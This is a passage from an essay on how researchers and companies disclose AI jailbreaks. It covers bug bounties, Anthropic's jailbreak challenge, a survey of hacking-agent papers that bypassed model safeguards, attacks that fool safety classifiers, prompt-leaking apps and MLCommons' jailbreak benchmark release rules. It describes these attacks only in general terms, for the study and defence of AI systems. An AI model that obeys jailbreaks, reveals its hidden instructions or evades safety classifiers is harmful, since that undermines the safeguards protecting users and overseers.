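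The newest channel is a US government clearinghouse, set up by an executive order of 2 June 2026, through which agencies handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Nine days after the order, a cabinet member learned of the Fable 5 bypass from a conversation with Amazon's chief executive. It isn't clear that the clearinghouse would have accepted a report about a jailbreak, which is different from a software flaw. Anthropic promised at the end of June to take part. There appear to be no public figures on how many reports the clearinghouse has received or how fast anyone has acted on them.

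### Paying for jailbreaks

Companies can also pay people to report jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made a model answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same reward for five questions on biology. Both required participants to keep all prompts, model answers, findings and communications with OpenAI confidential. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned these into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

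The higher reward might mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that OpenAI wants more people to look. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many people tried or succeeded.

Anthropic has shown that a company can safely publish figures on how often its defences were broken. It invited the public to get past eight levels of its defences, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams got through all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a method that was almost universal, and two used different jailbreaks for different levels. Customers and governments can see from these figures that the defences were strong but breakable, and attackers gain almost nothing from them. The good reasons for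 keeping a prompt confidential don't apply to the number of prompts that worked.

Anthropic later returned to private testing. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says the company limited that programme to invited researchers so that it could give them timely feedback. The need for timely feedback is a real constraint because somebody has to read every report. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

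Independent bounty programmes also collect jailbreaks. *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, from Mozilla's programme 0DIN, claims that 0DIN had eleven working jailbreaks of Fable 5 before Amazon's became news. 0DIN has an incentive to report a high number, and Anthropic considered all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June minor. But if the claim is even roughly right, the report that led to the shutdown was one of many and stood out mainly because of who made the phone call.

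### What authors do when nobody makes them

*Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien, examines how researchers behave in a field where the danger is obvious. It surveys 54 papers on AI hacking agents from 2023 to 2026, 35 found through a database search and 19 by following citations of two early papers. Happe scored each paper on eleven points that he and Cito drew from a US government guide to research ethics and the conference rules described above. Two AI models repeated the scoring, and Happe and Cito settled any disagreements.

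Authors usually took precautions in their own laboratories but did much less to protect everyone else. In 91% of the papers, they described precautions such as isolating the agent or having a person approve its actions. They acknowledged that someone could misuse the work in 31 papers, but reported a concrete countermeasure in only seven of those, compared with one of the 23 papers where they didn't mention misuse. That difference could be due to chance. However, authors who acknowledged misuse were clearly more likely to offer defenders general advice, so thinking about the danger does seem to have had a modest effect.

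Half the papers came without code or prompts, but only four of those 27 cited security as the reason. The other 23 had no statement about whether the code was available. Many academics never get round to publishing their code, so most of this withholding may have had nothing to do with safety. Papers released with code or prompts were more likely to discuss misuse than those without (70% versus 44%).

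In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards to make their agent work, and none reported telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers see such a bypass as a by-product rather than a finding. Happe and Cito could measure only what researchers wrote down, so a few may have emailed the developer privately without mentioning it.

Most of these papers predate the 2026 conference rules, which could still help. Happe and Cito are sceptical, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harms without doing anything about them. They want the rules to explicitly cover reporting bypasses and helping defenders.

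### Is a known weakness worth reporting?

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) describes an attack on five safety classifiers, along with a defence. The researchers told all five vendors in October and released the paper later that month. None of the vendors had replied when the researchers finished writing. The vendors had a few weeks at most before the release, which is little time to change a product, but the paper offers a defence they can adopt.

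*ADVERSA* (2026) jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without notifying the companies, on the grounds that the general approach was already well known and there was no new vulnerability to report. It still leaves out the prompts, because their exact wording could help an attacker.

These two decisions are somewhat inconsistent. If the wording is useful enough to keep from attackers, it's also useful to developers, who could test their next models on it. A weakness can also be well known and still unfixed, as Dave Kuszmar's complaint about Anthropic suggests. Sending the prompts to three companies would have taken little effort and revealed nothing to anyone else. The best argument against sending them is that developers already receive more reports than they can read, and many reports of old jailbreaks could make new ones harder to find.

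Disclosure works better when the recipient can act on it immediately. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) studied apps that reveal their hidden instructions to users. The researchers wrote to 368 app developers and to the platforms that host the apps. Many of the developers who replied were surprised that users could see the instructions. Some deleted personal information from them, and the developer of a popular travel app cancelled an access key that the instructions had exposed. The platforms acknowledged the reports but hadn't yet said what they would do. The developers' changes limited the damage but didn't fix the underlying weakness, which is in the platforms.

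Disclosure remains easiest for ordinary software flaws. *ChainAgent* (2026), which presents an AI tool that finds flaws in web applications, gave maintainers recommended fixes and at least 90 days to apply them. Nine of the flaws have received numbers in the official catalogue, which lets other people track them but doesn't show that they have been patched. The researchers also kept the tool's source code private, which protects other web applications until attackers have a similar tool, and that may be soon.

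### How to publish a test without its questions

When researchers publish a ranking of models, there is no obvious person to notify, as there is with a single flaw. MLCommons faced this problem in October 2026, when it tested eight open-weight models with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 19%. Because the models were open-weight, developers could not patch the copies already in use.

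The release rules in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* base the level of disclosure on how severe a weakness is, whether the attack transfers to other models, whether people could use it at scale, and whether the weakness can be fixed. MLCommons treated each decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. It published an overall grade for each model but reported results for each type of harm and each type of attack only as averages across all eight models. It withheld the prompts, the code, and the identity of the specific attacks.

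The rules don't specify how to weigh the factors, so another organisation could follow them and reach a different decision. But MLCommons explained how it applied them to the hardest categories. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than the average. It examined this category especially closely because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and because attackers need specialised knowledge to cause them. For child sexual exploitation, it consulted child-safety experts, who said that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can attach margins of error.

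Part of what MLCommons withheld was unreliable rather than dangerous, and it deserves credit for keeping the two reasons separate. The test began with only 24 prompts for each type of harm, so one different answer would move a model's pre-attack score for that harm by about four percentage points. The automated judge also made too many mistakes. The results MLCommons did publish are more informative than the UK institute's colour-coded results of 2024, since readers at least learn which models did badly overall. It is too early to know whether its disclosure rules have prevented any misuse or prompted any developer to improve a model.

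### Is "available on request" good enough?

Many of these researchers offer to share withheld material with people they approve, which may favour insiders. A scientist at a famous laboratory will probably get the data, while a student may not get a reply. A committee would probably not have approved the two master's students who replicated GPT-2. The Partnership on AI anticipated that checking applicants would take work, since anyone can claim to be a researcher, and would invite accusations of gatekeeping. It also warned that a company could use responsible publication as a cover for protecting its intellectual property.

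The objection is most serious when the author decides who gets access. Anyone who wants the complete material from *ADVERSA* has to ask the person whose results they may be trying to disprove. The scheme for Microsoft's DNA-screening data avoids this by giving the decision to an outside committee, which explains its refusals.

Other researchers can test a claim without the original material. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, plans to publish its code, settings, scoring rules and harmless examples, and to restrict only the sensitive prompts and images. Another team could write its own prompts and score them in the same way. Similar results would support the finding more strongly than an exact repetition, because they would show that it doesn't depend on one set of prompts. If the results differed, though, the team would need to see the originals to tell whether the prompts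 or a mistake had caused the difference.

MLCommons has another reply, which is that full openness can spoil the test people want to replicate. JailbreakBench, a rival test, requires contributors to publish their attacks so that others can reproduce the results. But developers can train their models on published prompts, which is why many evaluators hide their questions. Someone independent still needs to check the results, and the only outside review of the attacks that *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* mentions is by one of MLCommons' member organisations.

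Easier access makes leaks more likely. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on varying amounts of unsafe material and shares them under a strict research-only licence. Meta offered LLaMA on similar terms, and it leaked within a week. Sharing with a much smaller group would make a leak less likely, but would exclude most of the people who might find a mistake. The right choice depends on how much harm a leak would do. A set of mild jailbreak prompts would do little damage if it leaked, so it can be shared more freely.

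Authors could also put a time limit on the restriction. The Partnership on AI suggested announcing a date for reconsidering whether to release withheld material. For jailbreak prompts, a natural date would be when developers retire the tested models. Authors would first need to check that the prompts no longer work on newer models, and the result would be useful to publish.
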